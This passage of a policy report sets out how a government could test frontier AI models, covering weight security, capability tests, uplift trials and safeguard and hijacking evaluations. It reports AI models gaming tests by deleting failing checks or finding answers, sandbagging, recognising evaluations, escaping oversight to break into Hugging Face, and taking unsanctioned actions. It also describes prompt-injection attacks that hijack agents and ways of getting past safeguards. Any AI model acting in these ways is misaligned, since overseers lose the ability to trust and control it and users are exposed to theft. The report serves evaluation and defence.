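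An attacker might send an email that tricks a bank's AI agent into forwarding account details. This attack happens while the agent is in use and is meant to extract private information. The attacker needs only the ability to put text where the agent will read it, and may know nothing about the model. Someone who plants a backdoor in the same model works during training and must be able to alter its data or weights, but may not need access to the bank.

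These distinctions matter for a baseline because "the agent resisted hijacking" means little by itself. The agent may have withstood a few emails with crude hidden instructions from attackers who knew nothing about it, but might still fail against someone who had studied its weights and refined the instructions over thousands of attempts. Anyone can study the weights of an open-weight model, so an evaluator should assume a well-informed attacker for such models.

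NIST's 2026 draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. With the two indexes, other documents can refer to particular attacks precisely. A baseline could name the indexed attacks that every evaluator must try, so that evaluators in London and Washington could report on the same ones.

The taxonomy cannot supply the whole threat list, though. It classifies attacks without ranking them by likelihood or harm, and it leaves out harms that need no attack, such as a model freely explaining how to make a nerve agent or taking an unauthorised action, which by definition has no attacker. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also distinguishes cyberattacks that target AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

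### Weight theft and RAND's security levels

The usual scale for protection against weight theft comes from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop, and describes roughly what each kind of attacker could spend on one operation.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Resources for one operation |
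|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

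A level describes an organisation and its defences, so two companies with copies of the same model may be at levels 2 and 4 even though every test of the model would give the same result for both. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends practices that an assessor would have to examine. They include giving staff the least access they need, requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, encrypting the weights, watching for insider threats and hiring people to attempt break-ins. To check these, an assessor needs to interview employees and inspect records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

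A model test does suit one theft-related threat, which NIST's taxonomy calls model extraction. An attacker can send a model many questions and use the answers to train an imitation of it, or sometimes to recover details of its design, without breaking into anything.

Weak points often lie outside the developer's own offices. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' security, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a group of unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but prompting Mythos Preview could not have revealed the contractor's weakness.

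Developers already treat the security of model weights separately from dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists weight security and capability thresholds as separate elements. A policy can still base the level of security on a model's capabilities. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommended about RAND level 2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction and up to level 4 for one that could automate AI research.

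A company acting alone may be unable to reach the highest RAND levels. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to developers and data centres that hold frontier weights, so that it can help them detect threats. As a simpler step, a government running a baseline could ask each developer which RAND level it has reached, who checked this and when. This question does not apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights.

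### Criteria for including a threat

An agency could reasonably judge each candidate threat by how severe its harm would be, how well anyone can measure it, whether some user can act on the result, and whether the test or its publication would itself create danger.

Lawmakers tend to define severity by the size of a single disaster. California's SB 53 addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports a similar threshold, 50 deaths or $1 billion, in a bill proposed by Anthropic. Such a threshold works for biological weapons but is misleading for agent hijacking. One hijacked agent might cost a customer a few thousand dollars, but the same attack may work on every business that uses the model. An agency should therefore count the harm that one weakness could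 do everywhere the model is used.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating for safeguard bypasses that comes closer to this. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating is based on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the bypass is and how easy it is to deploy. It is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws.

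Some threats are much easier to measure than others. An evaluator can check automatically whether a model has broken into a practice network. Evaluators cannot let volunteers make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they have to rely on harmless substitutes. Hidden backdoors are even harder to test for, because an evaluator who does not know the trigger could try a million prompts and miss it. Tests for unauthorised actions fall somewhere in between. Misbehaviour in a test is informative, but, as Apollo Research points out, a failure to find scheming (a model pursuing its own goals while hiding them) is not strict evidence that there is none. Some of the risk also depends on how a company uses a model internally, which outsiders cannot observe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for placing assessors inside companies to examine such risks.

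Banks and utilities can act on the results of hijacking and hacking tests. Ordinary buyers can do little about a model's knowledge of pathogens, but the developer can restrict who uses the model, and health agencies can prepare.

Running a test can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed, because the evaluator deliberately brings out the ability that causes concern. A would-be attacker could also learn from a detailed, published biological test which steps are hardest and which model helps with them. But if an agency dropped every threat that is dangerous to test, it would drop the most serious ones. This criterion is more useful for deciding who runs a test and how much of it to publish than for ruling out threats.

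On these criteria, a first baseline should test six threats: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, help with chemical weapons, safeguard bypass, agent hijacking and unauthorised actions. For weight theft and poisoned training data, including backdoors, the government should ask developers for evidence about their own practices, because a clean test result would reassure people more than it should. Nuclear weapons are a severe enough threat to include, but a serious test would need classified knowledge, and a builder's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. Harmful manipulation is the closest call because it could do great damage, but evaluators still have trouble separating it from ordinary persuasion, and an American agency that tried would soon be accused of policing speech.

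### A narrow cyber baseline or a broad one

The reasons for covering only cyberattacks are mostly practical. The June order already gives agencies a mandate to assess them, the NSA and CISA have the expertise, and computers can score many of the tests. Almost every organisation runs software that needs repairs, so more of them can act on these results than on results for any other kind of dangerous help. Agencies might also agree on a short document within months, while a long one could take years and be out of date by the time it was published.

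These are good reasons to start with cyberattacks, but weaker reasons to measure only those. If the only official test is for hacking, developers and evaluators will probably focus on it and neglect other threats. Readers could also take a good result as a sign that the model is safe in general. And small evaluators most need official guidance on the threats that are harder to measure.

A model could do poorly on a hacking test and still be dangerous if its developer removed material on hacking from the training data but left the biology in, or trained the model specially for laboratory work. If a government relied on the hacking test alone, developers would also have an easy way to avoid attention. Supporters of a narrow baseline could answer that hacking ability is a fair proxy for other dangerous abilities, because models that become better at one demanding skill usually become better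 at others. This may hold for general-purpose models that companies train in similar ways.

A better objection to a broad baseline is that the list of threats will keep growing. Once it includes manipulation, interest groups will ask for tests of bias, misinformation and effects on jobs, and the baseline may lose the political support that security testing still has. The November proposal addresses this by limiting examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions. A baseline could adopt the same limit and require every new threat to meet the published criteria.

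Many developers and officials already look beyond cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, the day the president signed the order, names biological misuse, autonomy and alignment as concerns alongside cyber offence. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers, and the staff who assess risks at UK AISI and CAISSI, take seriously the possibility that terrorists will use AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Companies that sell in Europe must assess such risks anyway, so a cyber-only American baseline would spare them little work.

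The summer's incidents have added to the pressure. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in September, citing models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, asks for mandatory, independent evaluations before companies deploy models, including internally.

Although these incidents involved hacking, a test of cyber capabilities would have covered only part of what happened. It could have shown that OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face, but not whether they would do so without being asked. To find that out, an evaluator would have had to give the models a task with clear limits and watch whether they stayed within them.

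## Testing what a model can do

The cheapest way to find out whether a model can break into a network is to give it many practice targets and have a computer count how many it gets into. Automated tests suit hacking better than biology or chemistry, where knowing the right answers is only part of making a weapon. To assess biological and chemical threats, an evaluator may eventually have to study people who use the model.

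NIST's draft on automated testing, AI 800-2, is dated 30 January 2026. NIST took comments until the end of March, and the international network was still citing the draft in July, when the network issued its own guidance. NIST's newest AI drafts have numbers beginning SP 2400, so any final version may have a different number.

The network's guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under its new name, NAAIMES. It goes further than NIST's draft mainly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. It is otherwise narrower, leaving out the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents and how to build a new test. NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting results and covers agents as well as models that only answer questions, so a baseline would need to draw on both documents.

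### Running an automated test

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could attack small companies' websites without an expert's help. The evaluator first writes down the test's purpose and exactly what it should measure. The description should be specific enough that two evaluators would choose similar tasks, such as "finding and exploiting known kinds of flaw in common web software, with no human help" rather than "cyber capability". NAAIMES also recommends measuring the parts of an ability separately. If the evaluator scored only the whole task, a model that can find flaws but not exploit them would fail just like a model that can do neither, even though the first could be very useful to a human hacker.

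Ideally, the evaluator plans the experiments and drafts the report before getting access to the model, a practice called preregistration. This makes it harder to redefine success after seeing which definition gives the more convenient answer.

Most evaluators then look for suitable tasks in existing benchmarks. UK AISI says that Inspect, its free testing software, has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A benchmark's name may not describe its tasks accurately, so an evaluator should read some of them and check that they are varied and hard enough to separate the best models from good ones.

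Human scores also help readers interpret a model's score. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Without those figures, a reader might take a model's score of 45% in biology for a failure, when it is higher than the experts' score.

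The evaluator has to explain how the tasks relate to the threat. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A high score on any chemistry benchmark is only indirect evidence about chemical weapons, because a would-be attacker also has to obtain the ingredients and survive handling them. NAAIMES recommends using threat models and experts to justify the connection between tasks and threat. It also warns that evaluators who have decided to automate the grading tend to test abilities that a machine can grade easily rather than those they care about.

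The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries different prompts, gives the model tools such as a command line, and decides how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. A serious attacker would do the same, so a test at the default settings will probably understate the danger. The model's safeguards should usually be off, as they are in many of CAISI's tests.

Tuning can also make a score too high. If an evaluator adjusts the prompt until the model does well on 100 tasks and then reports its score on the same 100, the score partly reflects how well the prompt happens to fit those tasks. NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets: two to five tasks for experimenting by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator does not look at until the final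 run.

Under this advice, a small benchmark of 100 tasks would have only 20 to 30 left for the reported score. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. A baseline could avoid the problem by supplying a separate tuning set of perhaps 50 tasks and keeping all the other tasks for scoring.

The baseline must also specify how much evaluators may vary their methods between models. NAAIMES calls for identical scoring for every model but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This is the right rule for a security test, since attackers will use whatever works. But if an evaluator spends three weeks on one model and an afternoon on another, the difference in scores will mostly reflect the difference in effort. A baseline should therefore set a minimum amount of staff time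 and computing for each model and let evaluators choose the prompts.

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, even with the randomness setting at zero, so evaluators should run each task several times. UK AISI ran most of the tasks in its trends report ten times per model.

The way an evaluator combines these attempts can greatly change the result. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a target on each attempt has an average score of 10%, but over ten independent attempts it has a 65% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This second figure is called pass@10. It is the better measure when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the average is better when the target would lock the attacker out after one failure.

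Hacking tasks are straightforward to score. The evaluator hides a string of text, called a flag, where the model can reach it only by breaking in, and a computer checks whether the model has found it. A written laboratory protocol can't be checked this way, so evaluators often ask another AI model to grade it against a list of criteria. People should check a sample of those grades. UK AISI's graders score biology protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute also verified some of the protocols in a laboratory to make sure a good score meant a workable protocol.

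Someone then has to read the logs, because a model can get a high score by cheating. NAAIMES lists models searching for the answers online, deleting the checks their code fails, and finding a solution that someone left in the test environment. Switching off internet access prevents the online searches and makes another incident like the one at Hugging Face less likely.

Evaluators can also use logs to find out why a model scored low. The model may have misunderstood the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format or refused without saying so clearly. The company hosting the model may have run a compressed version to save money. Comparing a short trial run with the developer's published scores should reveal most of these problems before the evaluator pays for the full test.

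### How certain a score is

A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks scores 40%, but on another 100 tasks of the same kind it might have scored 35% or 46%. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks the model solved and n is the number of tasks. For a model that solved 40 out of 100 tasks, this is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 30% to 50%. If the evaluator had only 25 tasks left after tuning, the same 40% score would have an interval from about 21% to 59%.

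Suppose a second model scores 48% on a separate set of 100 similar tasks. The difference is 8 points, but its standard error is about 7 points, so the interval runs from about −6 to +22. The second model is probably better, but it could easily be no better. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 48% would need about 600 tasks for each model.

Giving both models the same tasks can make the comparison much more precise, because the evaluator can look only at the tasks where their results differed. If the second model solved nine tasks that the first failed, and the first solved only one that the second failed, the scores would still be 48% and 40%, but the interval for the difference would be about 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero. If the models instead differed on 48 tasks, split 28 to 20, the interval would be almost as wide as with separate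 sets of tasks. A baseline should therefore require evaluators to keep the result for each task, because the two overall percentages are not enough for a paired comparison.

The formula also fails when a model solves no tasks, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed. A model that fails all 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. This matters when testing dangerous abilities, since an attacker might need only one success.

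Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for testing a model on more tasks. NIST's report on benchmark statistics, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Running 100 tasks ten times each gives a precise estimate of accuracy on those 100 tasks but leaves much of the uncertainty about other tasks. Performance on other tasks matters more for security, because real attackers won't choose their targets from a benchmark.

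NIST suggests using generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can also estimate how hard each question is. NIST tested the method on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Executive Gov points out that the analyst must set it up correctly to get this benefit. A baseline could require only the simple formula and make mixed models optional, so that a small evaluator doesn't need to hire a statistician.

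### Why a precise score can still mislead

Adding tasks reduces the standard error but does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The most obvious risk is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability. UK AISI used SWE-bench, a public benchmark of programming tasks, to compare models with very basic supporting software to agents with the best software that outsiders had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by the institute's latest tests in 2025, but the institute could not tell whether such software had become less important or the benchmark too easy. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

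NAAIMES cites work by UK AISI in which models had higher success rates on hacking tasks when given larger budgets. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Breaking into a practice network without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better evaluator.

A model can also score well from memory, because the internet text it was trained on may include a benchmark's questions and answers. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a written description of a software fault, with no access to the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 53% on tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference probably arose because the models had seen the benchmark's projects in training.

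The simplest defence is to test models on unpublished tasks. NIST's programme for this will start with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will therefore not immediately help anyone who wants to measure hacking or biological risks.

Once every leading model solves nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show which model is more capable or how fast models are improving. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. GPQA Diamond was one of the three benchmarks that NIST used in AI 800-3.

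Security tests can also become too easy as models improve. In early 2024, the models that UK AISI tested could complete just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, the models it tested could complete half, and one had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. A baseline with only apprentice-level tasks would have become much less useful within two years.

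A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but up to October 2025 it had no evidence of them doing so unprompted.

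Checking the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" is worthwhile, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to report them. But their absence proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tasks help, but a practice network that must be safe and easy to score can't look completely real.

Finally, most people use a model as part of a larger system, with a search engine, company documents, other software and often extra safeguards. UK AISI's work on plasmids, which are rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, shows how much tools can add to a model's abilities. When the institute gave models web search and biological software, they could find the necessary DNA sequences in online databases from general instructions that did not name the sequences. They still struggled to design a whole plasmid. A test that only asked models biology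 questions, without giving them tools, would have missed their ability to find the sequences.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute addresses this problem in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should identify the risks of the particular system, build a realistic environment for it and collect representative data. They should measure how the system reached a result as well as the result itself, and combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judgement. For example, a test that checked only the refund would pass a customer service agent that refunded the right amount after opening another customer's file.

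Organisations can use the method in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) to design such tests, but no public baseline can cover every bank's software. A baseline could require evaluators to test each model in one or two standard systems, such as an agent with a web browser and a command line, and to tell buyers that they still need to test their own systems.

### Trials with people

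An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. For biological weapons, this is closer to what a government wants to know than any score for the model alone, because a model that scores well can still explain things badly, or a novice can ask it the wrong questions. NIST's draft guidance on these trials, SP 2400-801, dates only from 24 November 2026, so for now a baseline would have to rely on the ordinary principles of randomised trials.

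The organisers first recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about. If the threat is an amateur with no training, they would exclude biology graduates. A computer then randomly assigns each person to use the model or join the control group, so any difference between the groups should come from the model or chance.

The control group normally has internet access, because a real attacker would have it too. Choosing a control group has become harder now that search engines include AI-written answers and anyone can download a capable open-weight model. For testing whether releasing one more model would make the world more dangerous, the fairest control group might be people using the best model already freely available. A trial with that control group would probably show less uplift than one whose control group had no access to AI, though both results could be correct.

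The organisers also define success in advance and choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. Graders should not know which group produced the work.

In one trial, UK AISI asked people without expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

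Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks, including growing cells, that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material.

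The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of the core series of tasks. Four people (5.2%) succeeded in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

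Four successes against five cannot settle much. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The success rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the trial needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01 = 196 people per group. In practice that means at least 400 people in total, plus extras to cover dropouts.

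Hong and colleagues had about 76 people per group. In the internet group, 7% succeeded, so by the same formula the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 22%. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of a novice's small chance of success, which a government might well care about.

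Organisers can learn more from the same number of people by scoring how far each participant got. Hong and colleagues also did this, and found that people in the AI group were probably more likely to progress through the intermediate steps. A baseline should require these partial scores, because organisers otherwise learn very little from a trial in which almost everyone fails the whole task.

The trial's results also became outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Many people had attributed the novices' failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work, which may also have contributed. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended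 the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. A reassuring result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, argues that durable findings are hard to obtain from randomised trials of AI in general because the technology changes so quickly.

This kind of reanalysis suggests a cheaper way to keep a trial up to date. Organisers could save the questions that participants asked, put them to each new model and have experts grade the answers. They would miss some of the new model's effect, since better answers would have led people to ask different questions. But if the answers improved sharply, they would know to run the trial again.

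### Costs, timing and when to require each method

Once the software works, an automated test can take a few days. The cost depends mainly on how long the model works on each task. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each requires 1,000 attempts. That costs $5,000 if each attempt uses $5 of computing, or $200,000 if an agent works for hours and uses $200 per attempt.

Setting up the software is often the slower part. Evaluators need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage access to different developers' models, and powerful computers if they want to host open-weight models themselves. After a three-month trial, Apollo Research switched to Inspect because it had features that Apollo said would have taken months to build. UK AISI has since published an engineering playbook describing the rest of its testing infrastructure, with links to the public code.

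Trials with people are slower and more expensive. Paying 400 participants $25 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost $400,000, excluding laboratory rent, materials and supervisors. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had released newer models.

| Method | Main costs | Likely time | When a baseline should require it |
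|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Computing and engineers | Days, after weeks or months of setup | For every frontier model before release, and after major updates |
| Expert review of answers and logs | Specialists' time | Days to weeks | For a sample of every test, and in full when a result is surprising or near a threshold |
| Uplift trial with written tasks | Participants and graders | One to three months | When automated tests cannot rule out serious help with biological or chemical weapons |
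| Uplift trial in a laboratory | Participants, laboratory space, materials and supervisors | Six months to a year | Periodically, for the strongest models available |

A baseline that required a laboratory trial for every model would delay each release by months, and only the richest developers could comply. Separate trials would also be wasteful, because several models can share one control group. Comparing three models with the internet would take about 1,200 people in separate trials, but about 800 with a shared control group. A government is the obvious body to organise a shared trial, since rival developers would all benefit from the result and none has much reason to pay for the others.

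For most models, the automated tests would then be enough. If a model did clearly worse on them than earlier models that had given people little help in a trial, the evaluator could reasonably stop there, provided the elicitation was at least as thorough. A model that did better than any model in the last trial would need expert review immediately. The developer would have to decide whether to release it before a new trial could finish, so the baseline should also specify which precautions apply in the meantime.

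## Testing how well a model resists attack

A developer whose model could help someone make a weapon may still release it with safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block harmful answers. When evaluators test how well these safeguards or an agent resist attack, the result depends on the attacker as well as the model.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has several very different scores for resisting hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 0.5% of attempts against the model succeeded. The researchers then tried 2,679 attacks on Opus 4.5, each of which had worked on at least one model, and 2.5% succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*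 describes a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, and a buyer who saw only the percentage would not know what it meant.

A baseline should require every result to come with a description of the attacker's skill, hours, number of attempts, access and knowledge. NIST's draft classification of attacks already has terms for access and knowledge. "Two professional testers with ordinary paid accounts failed to get past the filters in 40 hours each" is much more useful than "the model resisted 99% of attacks".

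Testers can have advantages that real attackers lack, as long as they disclose them in the report. In Gray Swan's competition, entrants could read the conversation preceding their hidden instructions and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the entrants' success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since attackers with more skill or time could presumably do better.

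### Testing safeguards against misuse

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step process that the institute published for developers in February 2025. A companion template turns the steps into questions for developers to answer.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. For cyberattacks, the requirement should be that the safeguards stop users from carrying them out, and it should preferably name the attackers the developer has in mind. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks is not enough, because it may not prevent them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) follows this process for an imaginary developer. The attacker in its example has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

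Next, the developer describes its safeguards, which UK AISI divides into three kinds. System safeguards include refusals and filters. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective, for example by fixing newly discovered bypasses. The process doesn't cover protection against model theft.

The third step is gathering evidence. A developer can hire people to attack the safeguards (a red team), run existing sets of harmful requests or use automated attacks. Outsiders should do some of this work or check it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red team member tries to get as many as possible answered. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). It then plots how many requests each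 person got answered against the hours they spent. The curve might show that the first useful answer took one hour but the full set took 200.

Account bans complicate this measurement, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time attacking. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting testers continue, telling them when they would have lost an account, and adding the time a separate team needs to replace it to the attack time. If a tester attacked for ten hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking five hours to replace, the developer would record 25 hours.

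The fourth step is a plan for testing again after release. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended systems. It produces universal bypasses, which work on many kinds of harmful request, so a reassuring result from January would have needed rechecking. The imaginary developer's red team keeps working after release, and the company tries to forecast risk a month ahead so it can repair the safeguards or restrict access in time. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary placeholder.

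The last and hardest step is for the developer to decide whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are sufficient, and to write down why. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the questions of which measures to use and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. The example compares the time a novice would spend getting past the safeguards with the time the model would save. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than doing the work without the model, few people would bother. Closer cases need a numerical estimate of how long novices would persist, which relies partly on surveys of experts.

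A government could adopt most of this process unchanged. Its main weakness as a baseline is that developers write their own requirements, so a company can pass easily by assuming a weak attacker. The baseline should specify the attacker and the set of harmful requests, and leave the choice of safeguards to the developer.

### Testing agents for hijacking

A hijacking test pairs a legitimate task with a hostile one. A user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to send a security code to a stranger. The test takes place in a simulated office or bank, so obeying the hostile instruction causes no real harm. A program then usually checks the simulated accounts or the agent's actions to see whether the agent sent the code (*AutoPI*, 2026). An AI judge can assess what a program can't check.

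The evaluator should record what happened to both tasks, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Agent carries out the hostile task | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the user's task | Hijacked, and the user may not notice | Resisted |
| Agent does not complete the user's task | Hijacked, with a visible failure | Disrupted |

An evaluator that counted only hijackings would give a perfect score to an agent that stopped work whenever it saw something suspicious, even though anyone could disable that agent with an email. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents hardened in standard ways can learn to quit.

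The evaluator should also run each task without the hostile instruction. This shows how useful the agent normally is and whether it would take the harmful action anyway. A harmful action taken without the instruction is an unauthorised action rather than a hijacking. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models did.

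*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes WASP, a test of web-browsing agents that counts partial progress towards the attacker's goal separately from reaching it. Gray Swan's competition was stricter than most. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user did not reveal this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attackers' official success rate was 8.5% because the final message met the conditions in only about half of those cases. A bank would probably care more about the 16%, since it could lose money whether or not the final message revealed the attack.

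CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, is an early official example of these tests. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free test from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the victim's workplace.

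CAISI also found that an average can hide the most important result. The success rate averaged 57% across five hostile tasks, but it differed widely from task to task. So did the potential damage, since the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. A baseline should therefore require a separate result for each hostile task.

The model is now obsolete, but evaluators can still use the method. The collection of tests for Inspect includes AgentDojo with CAISI's extensions. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes the test as measuring both usefulness and resistance to attack.

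The largest set of results since then comes from Gray Swan's competition, which both institutes supported. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. CAISI had also found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

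The international network held a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so it is less useful for comparing models.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, so the arithmetic behind pass@10 applies here too. If each of k independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is:

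1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A model that resists 95% of attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can send 20 emails.

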